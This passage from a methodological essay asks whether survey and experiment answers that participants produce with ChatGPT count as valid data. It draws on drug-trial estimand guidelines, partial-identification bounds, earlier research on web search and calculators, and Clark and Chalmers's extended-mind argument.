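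The estimate of 0.36 also holds only if assistance doesn't change the spread of scores. If the assisted participants scored 1.5 standard deviations above the others, the largest advantage Asher and colleagues found, the spread would grow and the standardised effect would drop to about 0.33. If they all gave the same middling answer, the spread would shrink and the effect would be about 0.38.

### How drug trials treat extra medication

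Medical researchers have a fairly well developed way of handling a similar problem. Suppose a patient in a trial of a new painkiller also takes ibuprofen. The European Medicines Agency's text of an international guideline, *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), would class this as an "intercurrent event", which is something that happens after treatment begins and affects how researchers should interpret the measurements, or whether they can make them at all.

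Under the guideline's treatment-policy strategy, researchers use the patient's pain score whether or not she took ibuprofen. They want to know how patients fare when doctors prescribe the new drug and patients take whatever else they need. Under a hypothetical strategy, they want to know what her pain score would have been if no ibuprofen had been available. Her actual score does not directly show this, so they have to estimate it. According to the guideline, researchers may ask either question but should choose before they design the trial, and intercurrent events are "not to be thought of as a drawback to be avoided".

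The everyday average in the quiz corresponds to the treatment-policy question and the unaided average to the hypothetical one. However, patients in a trial take ibuprofen because they are in pain, much as they would outside it, whereas people taking a paid quiz lack everyday reasons to seek help, such as a sick child. Using every score regardless of help may therefore give a drug researcher a reasonable picture of ordinary practice. In the quiz it gives 50.4%, which reflects the help people sought under quiz conditions rather than in everyday life.

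According to the guideline, measures that prevent events which would normally occur in practice risk reducing a trial's external validity. This concern also applies to locking phones away to prevent assisted answers.

It also warns about vague hypotheticals. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that she can't get any or that she doesn't need any. Likewise, "if she had not used ChatGPT" could mean that the service was down, in which case she might have rung her sister, or that she already knew the answer.

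Deleting assisted answers can also bias the estimate. Suppose ten of the 500 people who don't know the answer ask the chatbot during the study, and nine of them get it right. The observed figure is 50.9%. Deleting all ten leaves 500 correct answers out of 990, or 50.5%, which is still too high because the deletion removed only people who didn't know. Researchers could instead use a composite strategy, which counts the event, here asking the chatbot, as part of the outcome. If they count anyone who asked as not knowing, they get 500 out of 1,000, which is correct. This estimate would be slightly too low if some of the ten had known the answer and were only checking.

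### When nobody knows which answers had help

All of this requires a record of who had help, which researchers often don't have. They may still be able to set limits on the answer. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, described a sample that mixes observations from the distribution of interest with observations from another distribution, where the analyst never sees which is which. The observations from the other distribution are errors only because of what the analyst wants to study, and would be the good data if she were studying that distribution instead.

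Suppose the health service observes 50.4% correct answers and knows only that at most 1% of answers were assisted. In the worst case, help changed all of the assisted answers from wrong to right, or all of them from right to wrong, so the unaided figure lies between 49.4% and 51.4%. If help never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the upper limit falls to 50.4%. If up to 9% of answers could be assisted, the worst-case range is 41.4% to 59.4%, which is too wide for most purposes.

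*Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) derives narrower limits for contaminated sampling, in which errors occur independently of the values of interest, than for corrupted sampling, in which errors may depend on those values. For the quiz with at most 1% assistance, the contaminated model would give a range of 49.9% to 50.9%, but it assumes that people who ask for help know as much as people who don't. If participants ask because they don't know the answer, the quiz data are corrupted in this technical sense, and the wider range is the safe one to report.

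The data place far looser limits on the everyday average. If everyone who asked in the study would also ask at home, and people would ask at home 40% of the time, then the everyday answer is missing for 39% of cases. Even if help never does harm, the everyday average could be anywhere from 50.4% to 89.4%.

### Four tests

The calculations suggest four questions to put to any assisted answer:

1. **What is the target system?** If it is the person alone, the estimand is the unaided average. If it is the person with her tools, the estimand is the everyday average.
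2. **Does assistance in the study resemble assistance in the setting of interest?** The rate of use matters, and so do the people who ask, what they ask and what they stand to lose. If these differ, the observed average can miss the everyday one by a long way.
3. **Does the person endorse the answer, or would she act on it?** If she pasted it without reading it, it says something about the model and about her willingness to paste, but little about her opinions or plans.
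4. **Did anyone record the use and the model?** Without a record, researchers cannot separate aided from unaided answers, and nobody can repeat the study with the same tool.

If the target is the person alone, an assisted answer is an error, or at best a missing observation, even if she sincerely endorses it. If the target is the person with her tools, the answer counts as data only if it passes the tests of resemblance and record, and usually of endorsement too. Many assisted answers from online panels would not count as data for either target.

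### Five cases

A memory test is the easiest case to classify. A psychologist shows participants twenty words and asks for them ten minutes later, and one participant has photographed the list and has ChatGPT read it back. The test is meant to measure her own memory, so her answer is an error even if she is certain that the list is right. A record of her ChatGPT use is useful only because it lets the psychologist know to treat her score as missing.

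The health-knowledge survey is a harder case. Aung (2026), in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*, argues that such surveys may increasingly measure people's access to AI tools and their skill in using them. Aung assumes that survey responses should reflect what respondents themselves know, believe or have experienced. On that assumption, assisted scores will overstate how much a population knows, even when participants are trying in good faith to answer correctly.

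Aung is also concerned that assistance could distort trends, comparisons between groups and correlations. With the quiz figures, if knowledge stays at 50% while assistance in the survey rises from 1% to 10%, the score rises from 50.4% to 54%, and the increase may be wrongly credited to an education campaign. The same gap can appear between two equally knowledgeable age groups if one uses more assistance. Correlations can also change. Suppose 80% of the 500 people who know a fact get vaccinated, compared with 40% of the 500 who don't. If 50 of those who don't know find the answer with a chatbot and are otherwise typical, the vaccination rate among people with correct answers drops to about 76%. Knowledge then looks less closely related to behaviour than it is. Aung presents no data on how often these distortions occur, and at the 1% rate on Prolific most would be small.

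Whether Aung's argument holds depends on what the health service wants to know. To find out whether people can recognise a stroke, it needs to measure unaided knowledge, because there may be no time to consult anything. But people deciding whether to take antibiotics for a cold have time to ask a chatbot. Their access to one and skill in using it help determine whether they decide correctly, so the health service needs a measure that includes both. Scores from an ordinary online survey would not provide this, because respondents use assistance too rarely and in ways too unlike a worried parent's. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Weber, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2026) used more suitable evidence: 825,000 interactions from ChatGPT histories that 300 users obtained under European data-protection law and donated.

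Aung recommends questions about personal experience, realistic scenarios, consistency checks, and comparisons of supervised with unsupervised surveys. Those comparisons would measure the problem directly. Questions about personal experience are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because more than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found used AI-supplied content in personal or subjective answers.

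In an attitude poll, whether an assisted answer is an error depends mostly on whether the respondent endorses it. Suppose a pollster asks whether the government should cap rents. One respondent asks ChatGPT which option to tick and ticks it. Another asks for the arguments, finds one persuasive and would now vote accordingly. The first answer is an error. The second is a sincere opinion, but the poll prompted her to form it. Most voters have had no such prompt, so her answer would mislead a pollster who wants to know what the public thinks this week.

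Polls are more vulnerable to error when some groups use AI more than others. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, in a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, participants who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say they had used AI writing assistance. If an LLM softens what people write, it will soften Republicans' answers more often than Democrats', and the parties will seem to differ in tone because of their AI use rather than their politics.

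An AI-translated reply can be good data for one research question and bad data for another. Suppose someone writes in Polish that she wants her drone footage deleted, and ChatGPT translates it into English. If the translation is accurate, a researcher can use it to count how many people want deletion, but it may be useless for studying how angry people sound. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, De Souza Santos, Santos and Baldassarre (2026) reanalysed four datasets and similarly concluded that AI assistance may influence findings differently depending on the type of analysis.

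Sehgal and colleagues' classifier did not count translating or polishing a participant's own answer as assistance. When the study's task was itself to translate something, it counted ChatGPT's translation as help with knowledge. Xu and Malkin made no such distinction, because a researcher who sees only the finished text cannot tell editing from invention. They add that editing would not affect a study's results, which is true of the count of people who want deletion but not of the study of anger. Asking participants to submit the original along with the translation would solve much of the problem.

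Researchers can also treat different kinds of help differently in one study. For example, a health service could accept translation as part of normal participation while estimating what people would have answered without looking up the facts. *Dealing with multiple intercurrent events using hypothetical and treatment policy strategies simultaneously* (2025) shows how to define such mixed targets for drug trials.

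Suppose a customer is choosing between two insurance policies. Policy A costs £300 a year, and she pays the first £500 of any claim. Policy B costs £450, and she pays the first £100. If she has a one in five chance of making one large claim in a year, A costs her £400 on average (300 + 0.2 × 500) and B costs £470. She gives both policies to ChatGPT, which recommends A, and she chooses it.

A regulator who wants to know which policies people buy should count her choice of A, provided that she would buy it with her own money and that customers really do consult an LLM in this way. A hypothetical choice in a ten-minute survey gives little assurance of either. An economist who wants to know how much she dislikes risk would need to see her conversation with ChatGPT as well as her choice. B might suit her better if an unexpected £500 bill would be a disaster for her. If she told ChatGPT so, its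 advice may have helped her choose what she wanted. If she didn't, her choice may reflect only the model's tendency to compare average costs.

### Objections to treating assistance as normal

The strongest version of the baseline view is that people now think and write with LLMs, so their assisted answers are ordinary human behaviour and researchers should accept them as such. Rilla and colleagues raise this possibility without endorsing it. There are several objections to this view, some stronger than others.

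One objection to treating assisted answers as data is that participants use LLMs to get a boring task over with. Xu and Malkin point out that people who fill in scientific surveys gain nothing from the results, so with payment as their only reward, some may be content to finish as quickly as possible. A defender can reply that people also use ChatGPT at home to save time on chores. It also isn't clear that using an LLM saves time in surveys. The suspected LLM users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant and most of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk.

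The two settings differ in whether people bear the consequences of a bad answer. Someone who buys the wrong insurance has to live with it, while someone who gives a careless answer in a paid survey is paid anyway. This is a strong reason not to infer everyday behaviour from paid surveys, but researchers can still study assistance where people use it for their own purposes.

Others object that researchers should not have to accept data from participants who broke the platform's rules, which is a fair complaint about conduct but does not show that the data are invalid. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 assisted submissions where the study's instructions explicitly prohibited AI. Researchers had made a payment decision on 60 of them, and paid for all 60. Permission and validity are separate. If the psychologist forgets to forbid phones in the memory test, the photographed list is still useless.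 Conversely, the drug-trial guideline lists prohibited medication among the things patients might take, and taking it does not by itself remove a patient from the analysis.

Rule-breaking also does damage because people who break a rule have a reason to hide it. When they hide their LLM use, researchers have no record of which model they used or what they asked it, and people willing to hide it may differ from those who would use an LLM openly. A breach is therefore good evidence that an answer will fail the tests, although the breach itself is not the reason to reject the answer.

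A more serious problem is that many participants may submit answers from the same model. Xu and Malkin measured how close in meaning answers were, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Pairs of suspected LLM answers averaged 0.535, and pairs of other answers averaged 0.347. Shared answers make a study less precise. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 participants pass on the same answer from the same model. For conclusions meant to hold across models, the study is then only as precise as one with about six independent participants, because a different model might have changed all 400 answers at once. If only ten participants passed on the model's answer, the study would be as precise as one with about 917.

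Defenders of keeping assisted answers reply that the sameness may be real. If 400 people in every 1,000 ask the same chatbot about fevers and get the same bad advice, a health service would want to know, and removing their answers to make the data look more varied would hide the problem. This is a good reason to keep the answers when a study describes what people do with a particular model. The usual statistical methods are still unsuitable, because they treat participants as independent even when they used the same model. A study of assisted behaviour needs to include several models, as well as many people, before it can support conclusions about AI assistance in general.

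Models also change. All the major providers released new ones between Xu and Malkin's data collection and the end of their analysis. In the quiz, if the chatbot improves from 90% to 95% correct, the everyday figure rises from 66% to 68%, even if nobody learns anything or changes a habit. Unaided knowledge presumably changes more slowly, so it is a better basis for theories meant to last.

But many useful figures go out of date. Pollsters measure voting intentions even though these can change within months. If researchers record who asks a model, how often and which one, they can update the everyday figure when a new model arrives by repeating the test on the new model and checking whether people's habits have changed. If they report only the 66%, they have to start again. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to publish a single assisted score as though it were a lasting fact about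 people, but only a weak reason not to collect such scores.

The last objection is that assisted answers could do harm beyond the study, because developers may train later models on research data. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that LLM answers in crowdsourced data may degrade those models. Lin, in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, likewise expects contamination to feed back into training data over time. A model trained on an earlier model's text as if people had written it would be a poor guide to people, including for psychologists who use LLMs to simulate participants.

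This is a good reason to keep assisted answers out of a training set that is supposed to contain human writing. It doesn't make them errors in a study of how people use chatbots, because a training set and a study can have different targets. The same answers can be used in the study and kept out of the training set if they are labelled. A researcher who provides the chatbot can label them automatically. When a participant has hidden her use of ChatGPT, nobody can label the answer reliably, and anyone who later uses the data will assume she wrote it herself.

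## How did researchers treat earlier aids such as search engines and calculators?

People taking online surveys could search for answers long before ChatGPT, and pupils had pocket calculators decades before that. Researchers and examiners made room for these tools, mostly by recognising a second ability alongside the one they had originally tested. They still forbade the tools when they wanted to measure the original ability. This history therefore only partly supports the argument that researchers should accept AI-assisted answers because science always absorbs new tools in the end.

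### Looking up political facts

For decades, political scientists have asked people factual questions about politics, such as how long a US senator's term is (six years). They use the scores to measure how much people know without looking it up, because people who know more about politics tend to vote more and hold more consistent opinions. An interviewer in the room would notice someone looking up an answer, but online surveys have no interviewer. DeBell's *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys* reports that in the 2016 American National Election Study, 23% of people interviewed face to face knew the length of a senator's term, compared with 45% of those who answered online. Lookups may not explain the whole gap, since different kinds of people may have responded to each format.

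Clifford and Jerit (2014), in *Is There a Cost to Convenience?*, randomly assigned students to answer a survey in a laboratory or online. The online group scored higher, and 11% of them admitted browsing the web during the survey, compared with 1% in the laboratory.

Clifford and Jerit (2016), in *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, asked people in several kinds of sample whether they had got help, using a question worded to make admission easy. Between 24% and 41% of students said yes, compared with 14% of a YouGov panel and 4% to 7% of Mechanical Turk workers. In their explanation, Mechanical Turk workers who stop to search lose time they could spend on another paid task, while students have time to spare and like to feel well informed. Some people who search may not think of it as cheating. Clifford and Jerit cite experiments in which people told to use the internet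 for trivia questions took credit for their higher scores and rated themselves as more knowledgeable.

Researchers also tested ways to stop lookups, in an experiment with 845 students. With only the standard introduction, 41% admitted looking something up. The figure was 22% among students who were asked sympathetically not to search, 16% among those given a 30-second timer on each question, and 9.5% among those asked to pledge, yes or no, to answer without help. The average score was 5.1 out of 8 with the standard introduction and 4.4 in the pledge group. If fewer lookups caused the whole drop, searching added about 2.2 correct answers for each student who would have searched without the pledge (0.7 / 0.319). Students who looked things up typically took 27 seconds per question, so the 30-second limit left many of them enough time and may have hurried the honest students.

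Self-reports of lookups are unreliable, because a pledge may make people less willing to admit a lookup as well as less likely to do one. DeBell therefore used "catch questions", which are so obscure that anyone who answers correctly has almost certainly looked up the answer, and found that many people lie about doing so. Strongly worded instructions still cut lookups by about two thirds. Adding a promise, and a reminder to anyone who got caught, reduced the rate to 3%.

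The most direct evidence comes from browsing records. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, tracked the devices of 685 members of a German panel and found that 23% looked up at least one answer over several surveys, though the rate on any single item was between 0% and 12%. Sehgal and colleagues later found the same pattern with ChatGPT. In an American panel that took a pledge, only four of 409 people looked anything up, and none of the four admitted it. This low rate can't be attributed entirely to the pledge, because every member of the American panel took it and the questions differed from the German ones.

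### Whether lookups spoiled the measure

Looking up answers would be a modest problem if it raised everyone's score equally. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020), in *How Internet Search Undermines the Validity of Political Knowledge Measures*, tested whether it does in two experiments with about 2,000 students. They asked half to promise not to look anything up and told the other half that searching was fine. The first two rows below come from the second experiment and the rest from both combined.

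| | Lookups discouraged | Lookups allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Students who looked something up | 22% | 72% |
| Average score out of 10 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Correlation of score with interest in politics | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of score with effort put into the survey | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Women's average compared with men's, in standard deviations | 0.18 lower | 0.03 higher (not significant) |

Once students could search for answers, their political knowledge scores depended less on whether they followed politics and more on whether they took surveys seriously. The usual gap between men and women vanished, partly because women put in more effort and looked up more answers. A researcher comparing an old interview survey with a new online one might wrongly conclude that women had caught up with men in political knowledge.

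Munzert and colleagues are less concerned about lookups. They marked every looked-up answer as wrong, reran their statistical models of who knows what about politics, and found no substantive differences. Much of this disagreement probably arises because lookups were far rarer in the German panel than among students who were allowed to search, but that does not explain all of it. In a national American sample, Smith and colleagues found that knowledge scores predicted voting among people who had not looked up a catch question, but not among the 11% who had. Munzert and colleagues found no significant difference of this sort, though their much smaller sample made one harder to detect. Their conclusion seems reasonable for a survey in which few people search, but it would be risky to rely on it for a class of undergraduates.

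### Recall and search as separate abilities

Other political scientists had already questioned whether memory was the right thing to measure. Voters know when an election is coming and can read up for it, but they get no warning of a survey. Prior and Lupia's *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (2008) reported an experiment with 1,220 American adults in the weeks before the 2004 presidential election. Everyone got the same 14 questions. Half had one minute per question, and half had 24 hours for the whole set. Some people in each half earned a dollar for every correct answer.

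People who had a minute to answer got 4.5 right on average without pay and 5.0 with pay. Those who had 24 hours averaged 5.4 without pay and 5.6 with it. Prior and Lupia called the ability to answer at once "quick recall" and the ability to find answers when given the chance "political learning skills".

The people who did well at quick recall were not always the ones who did well with more time. People over 60 did no better than people under 35 at quick recall, but they answered between 1 and 1.5 more questions correctly when given a day (after adjusting for education, income and other factors). Among those earning a dollar per answer, people who followed politics closely beat the least interested by 2.3 questions when given a minute, but by only 1.1 when given a day. A quick-recall quiz therefore underrates some people who would be reasonably well prepared on polling day.

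Both measures capture more than they were meant to. Even with 24 hours and a cash incentive, people averaged 5.6 out of 14 on questions whose answers were mostly on public record, so presumably many never searched. Their scores reflect willingness to search as well as skill, a problem Smith and colleagues also found when they allowed lookups. Prior and Lupia took the higher score of the paid group with one minute per question as evidence that people think harder when paid, but DeBell suggests the money may have led some of them to search the web instead. In one study DeBell cites, most lookups took between 33 and 37 seconds, which is within the one-minute limit.

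Even researchers who wanted to prevent lookups accepted the distinction between recall and search. Smith and colleagues agree that finding political information is a relevant skill and say it needs its own measure. Kleinberg and Lau (2019), in *Importance of Political Knowledge for Effective Citizenship*, went further and concluded that internet access can substitute for knowledge stored in memory, especially among people who grew up with the internet. Under this distinction, a looked-up answer is an error in a test of recall but good data in a test of search. That fits the first of the four tests set out earlier, which is whether a study is about the person alone or the person with her tools.

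In practice, researchers did not give the two abilities equal attention. DeBell, Smith and their colleagues worked mostly on stopping lookups, and Smith's team was still calling for a separate measure of search skill twelve years after Prior and Lupia published their experiment. This should discourage anyone who hopes that behavioural scientists will soon measure assisted behaviour as carefully as they now exclude it.

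### Calculators in mathematics tests

Mathematics examiners faced a similar choice. The question "What is 17.5% of £240?" tests arithmetic if pupils have no calculator, but if they have one, it tests whether they know which calculation to do. England's GCSE mathematics examination, which most pupils take at 16, tests both skills. One of its three papers forbids calculators, the other two allow them, and the marks are combined into a single grade.

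But examiners have sometimes restricted calculators after allowing them. The College Board, which runs the SAT for American university applicants, first allowed calculators in 1994. In 2016 it introduced a section that banned them, and it dropped the ban when the test moved to computers in 2023 and 2024. England's national tests for 11-year-olds used to include a calculator paper but have not allowed calculators since 2014. Examiners in the two countries differed over what they wanted pupils of a given age to be able to do without a calculator.

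Education researchers also studied whether calculators weaken pupils' ability to do mathematics without them. In *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators in ordinary lessons generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade (about age nine), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Aimee Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*. She found that pupils who learned with calculators improved on tests that allowed them. Results on tests without calculators were mixed, but she found no sign of harm.

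Researchers in these studies could separate the effects of learning with a calculator from those of using one during a test, because they knew which tests allowed calculators. Invigilators can also enforce a ban in exams. Researchers have neither advantage when participants in an online survey secretly use a chatbot, so the calculator is a better precedent for supervised studies than for online panels.

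### The Google effect on memory

Psychologists also tested whether search engines change what people remember, including in four experiments reported by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) in *Google Effects on Memory*. In the first, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then identified the colour of words on a screen. They were slower with computer-related words such as "Google", especially after hard questions, which suggested that not knowing an answer had made them think of the internet. In other experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer. They remembered the statements better if they believed the computer would erase them. When the computer saved a statement, they sometimes forgot its wording but remembered which folder it was in.

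The idea spread widely, but the evidence has held up poorly. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the colour experiment by Sparrow and colleagues as part of a large project to replicate well-known social science studies, and found no significant effect with 234 participants. Sparrow objected that they had changed the task and used outdated words. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, then repeated the experiment in Germany with newer words and a procedure closer to the one Sparrow described. The results from the 89 people in the main analysis were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Yet 73% of those who answered a follow-up question said they would normally look up a hard question online, so people can evidently rely on the internet without the word "Google" slowing them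 down in a colour task.

The finding about saved and erased statements has replicated somewhat better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it, but only when a practice round had shown people that the computer saved things reliably. The original study had no such round, as McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* points out, so it is unclear why the effect should now need one. *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing in children* (2026) found a similar effect with written lists. Children and adults who expected to have a list during a memory test recalled fewer of the words without it, and reported using memory strategies less.

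This is decent evidence that people put less effort into memorising what they expect to have at hand. It is not evidence that their memory has become worse in general, since they may remember perfectly well when they know they will need to. Likewise, a person who stops memorising facts that ChatGPT can supply may be just as able to memorise them as before. There is also reason for caution about early reports of lasting effects from AI, because researchers had cited Sparrow's paper about 1,300 times by October 2020, even though two teams had failed to reproduce its first experiment by then.

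### Who counted as the normal participant

Psychologists had also argued about what is normal when no tool was involved. In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan criticised their colleagues for treating people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies as representative of humanity. They cited a review of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population.

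One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. In a study from the 1960s, American students saw the two lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled at all. The American result was correct for American students, but a psychologist would be wrong to assume that it describes human perception in general.

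Behavioural researchers were choosing a "baseline" long before LLMs, often without noticing. They sampled students at their own universities because it was easy, then drew conclusions about people in general. Drawing conclusions about "human reasoning" from participants who aren't allowed to consult anything could be a similar leap.

The parallel gives defenders of assisted answers only limited support. Henrich and his colleagues wanted researchers to study more kinds of people and to be careful about whom their results described. They did not propose discarding the American results or replacing one universal standard with another. Students also cannot set aside their upbringing for a study, but they can set aside ChatGPT, so researchers can still create an unaided condition and compare it with the assisted one.

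### Where LLMs break the analogy

Search engines and calculators mostly help with questions that have right answers. An LLM will also supply an opinion on rent control, with reasons and a moving anecdote to support it. People could always copy someone else's opinion from the web, but they had to find one that fitted the question and reword it. An LLM removes most of that work. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants do ask for this kind of help.

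LLMs may have reversed the incentives for seeking outside help. Clifford and Jerit explained the low rates of lookup on Mechanical Turk by noting that looking up a senator's term is extra work for no extra pay, whereas having an LLM write a paragraph can save work. Xu and Malkin suspected most of their Mechanical Turk participants of doing so, although the people on the platform may also have changed in the intervening decade. If people who took the survey seriously were more likely to look up answers, people who don't may be more likely to use LLMs, and the resulting bias could run in the opposite direction.

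Catch questions don't work well for detecting AI-assisted opinions either. A participant who correctly gives the year of an obscure court case probably looked it up, because hardly anyone knows it, but a participant could hold any opinion, however unusual. Researchers therefore have to examine how participants produced their answers, which is why Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and asking participants directly about AI use.

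It is also harder to split opinions or personal experiences into two constructs than to separate recall from search, which are both abilities of the participant and have right answers to score. A researcher could perhaps separate someone's offhand opinion from her opinion after consulting an LLM, provided that she still holds the second view once the conversation is over. For personal experience, there may be nothing to split. An LLM can help a crime victim describe a burglary more clearly in a survey, and her account is still evidence about the burglary. But if the LLM invents the burglary, there is no second construct that the answer could validly measure.

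## Is an answer reached with AI the person's own thinking?

Suppose a survey respondent asks ChatGPT about rent control, reads its arguments and then ticks "agree". Whether the opinion is hers depends partly on what counts as her thinking. Most people would probably say that she thinks with her brain and that ChatGPT only gave her something to think about, but some philosophers argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind, so an answer she reaches with it could be as much her own as one she reaches alone.

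### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that a person's thinking can include tools outside the head.

One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine a shape making a quarter turn, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. People often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, not just to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work is part of her thinking, it is hard to see why the button's work isn't. The button is outside her head, but whether that matters is the point in dispute. The general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that if something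 outside the head does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers apply similar reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes down what he needs to know. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, every explanation of his behaviour would need an extra step about the notebook. Nobody adds a similar step about memory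 when explaining what Inga does.

Not every handy object counts as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he endorsed it earlier. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They would be much less inclined to call something Otto's belief if he had looked it up once in a guidebook.

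### A chatbot in place of the notebook

The table applies these conditions to a chatbot someone opens once during a survey and to one they have used every day for years.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Chatbot opened once in a survey | Chatbot used daily for years |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it | No | Perhaps, for some tasks |
| He can get at the information easily | Mostly, if she words the question well | Yes, unless she is offline or the study forbids it |
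| He automatically endorses what he finds | Only if she believes the answer and doesn't just paste it | Depends on how much she checks |
| He endorsed the information earlier | No | Only for things she told it to keep |

The chatbot in the survey is much like the guidebook. Sehgal and colleagues found that weekly ChatGPT users had AI help with only 1% of their submissions, so even regular users mostly fail the test of constant use when they take part in studies. Clark and Chalmers consider a similar case, in which someone sometimes answers "I don't know" without checking his Filofax, and write that the information in it then counts less clearly as part of what he believes.

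Someone might still depend on a chatbot in just one part of her life. Clark and Chalmers allow that a waiter at a favourite restaurant could hold a customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, even though she relies on him for nothing else. Likewise, a woman who has used ChatGPT for three years to help her write to her landlord may rely on it for letters almost as Otto relies on his notebook, but not for a health quiz.

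The chatbot also differs from the notebook because it composes most of its answers on the spot, whereas Otto's address was already written down before he looked. If a parent with no view on how long a fever can safely last asks ChatGPT, she might get a different answer on another day. The chatbot could at most be part of how she forms a belief, like the Tetris button. It would be more like the notebook if she had told it to keep a list of her child's medicines and always checked that list before giving a dose.

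In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not count as part of a person's mind, unless the person was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". That exception covers many more people now. In an interview quoted on Stephen Downes's website, Clark predicted that people would soon "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I."

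### How much to trust it

Automatic endorsement is the hardest condition to apply to AI. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people who use ChatGPT sensibly check its answers, at least when they matter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) therefore concludes that a well-used LLM is "consulted, not extended".

That seems slightly too strict. Clark's later summary of the conditions, which Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa quote in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, requires only that people endorse the information "more or less automatically" and don't usually scrutinise it. People sometimes double-check their own memories, so someone who checks one answer in twenty might still qualify.

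Oddly, however, a person who believes whatever ChatGPT tells her meets the condition better than one who asks for sources. Shaw and Nave, whose Tri-System Theory adds AI to the psychology of reasoning, call this uncritical habit "cognitive surrender". If such a habit can make a chatbot part of someone's mind, then being part of a mind doesn't show that the chatbot's answers are good. Clark and Chalmers can accept this. They describe a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and on their view he has a false belief.

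Clark later wrote in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". He also wants people to practise what he calls extended cognitive hygiene, which *Doom Researching* (2026) explains as the critical habits that keep outside help from degrading a person's own thinking. People should be as discerning about what they let AI do for them as about what they let into their heads. For example, a scientist might have AI find a reference or convert a unit, but decide for herself which questions matter and what to conclude.

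Clark's advice is compatible with automatic endorsement if people first choose carefully what to trust and then trust it. Otto presumably took some care over what he wrote down. One careful choice isn't enough with a chatbot, because the same program may be reliable about antibiotics but unreliable about a clause in a tenancy agreement.

Clark also keeps the person at the centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his earlier view that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", with the brain as its most active part. This fits someone who asks ChatGPT a question or two, but not someone who delegates the whole task to an AI agent and may step in only to pass a bot test. In that case the participant would be an extension of the agent, if anything is an extension at all.

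In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark connected an LLM to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and asked whether this made the LLM an extended system. They concluded that it did not. Their conclusion is about the LLM, so it doesn't settle whether an LLM can extend the mind of someone who uses it.

### Studying the whole crew

For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how crews navigated US Navy ships. Near land, sailors took the bearings of landmarks, a colleague recorded them, and another drew them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position. No single sailor worked out the position, so Hutchins studied the crew together with its instruments and procedures, and avoided the question of whose mind a tool belongs to.

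This approach is called distributed cognition. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts it with the extended mind, which concerns whether a tool has become part of one individual's cognitive system. Researchers who study distributed cognition examine how people, tools and established practices coordinate the work, and need not decide whether the chart was part of anyone's mind.

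The method suits the study of much everyday assisted behaviour. A parent whose child has a fever may read a thermometer, ask ChatGPT, ring her sister and look at the leaflet in the medicine box. A researcher could record what each of them contributed and who noticed a mistake. But the result describes how the household reached a decision, so it is of little use to a pollster who needs one opinion from each respondent. Nor can a psychologist measure each person's ability from the joint outcome.

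### Finishing someone's sentence

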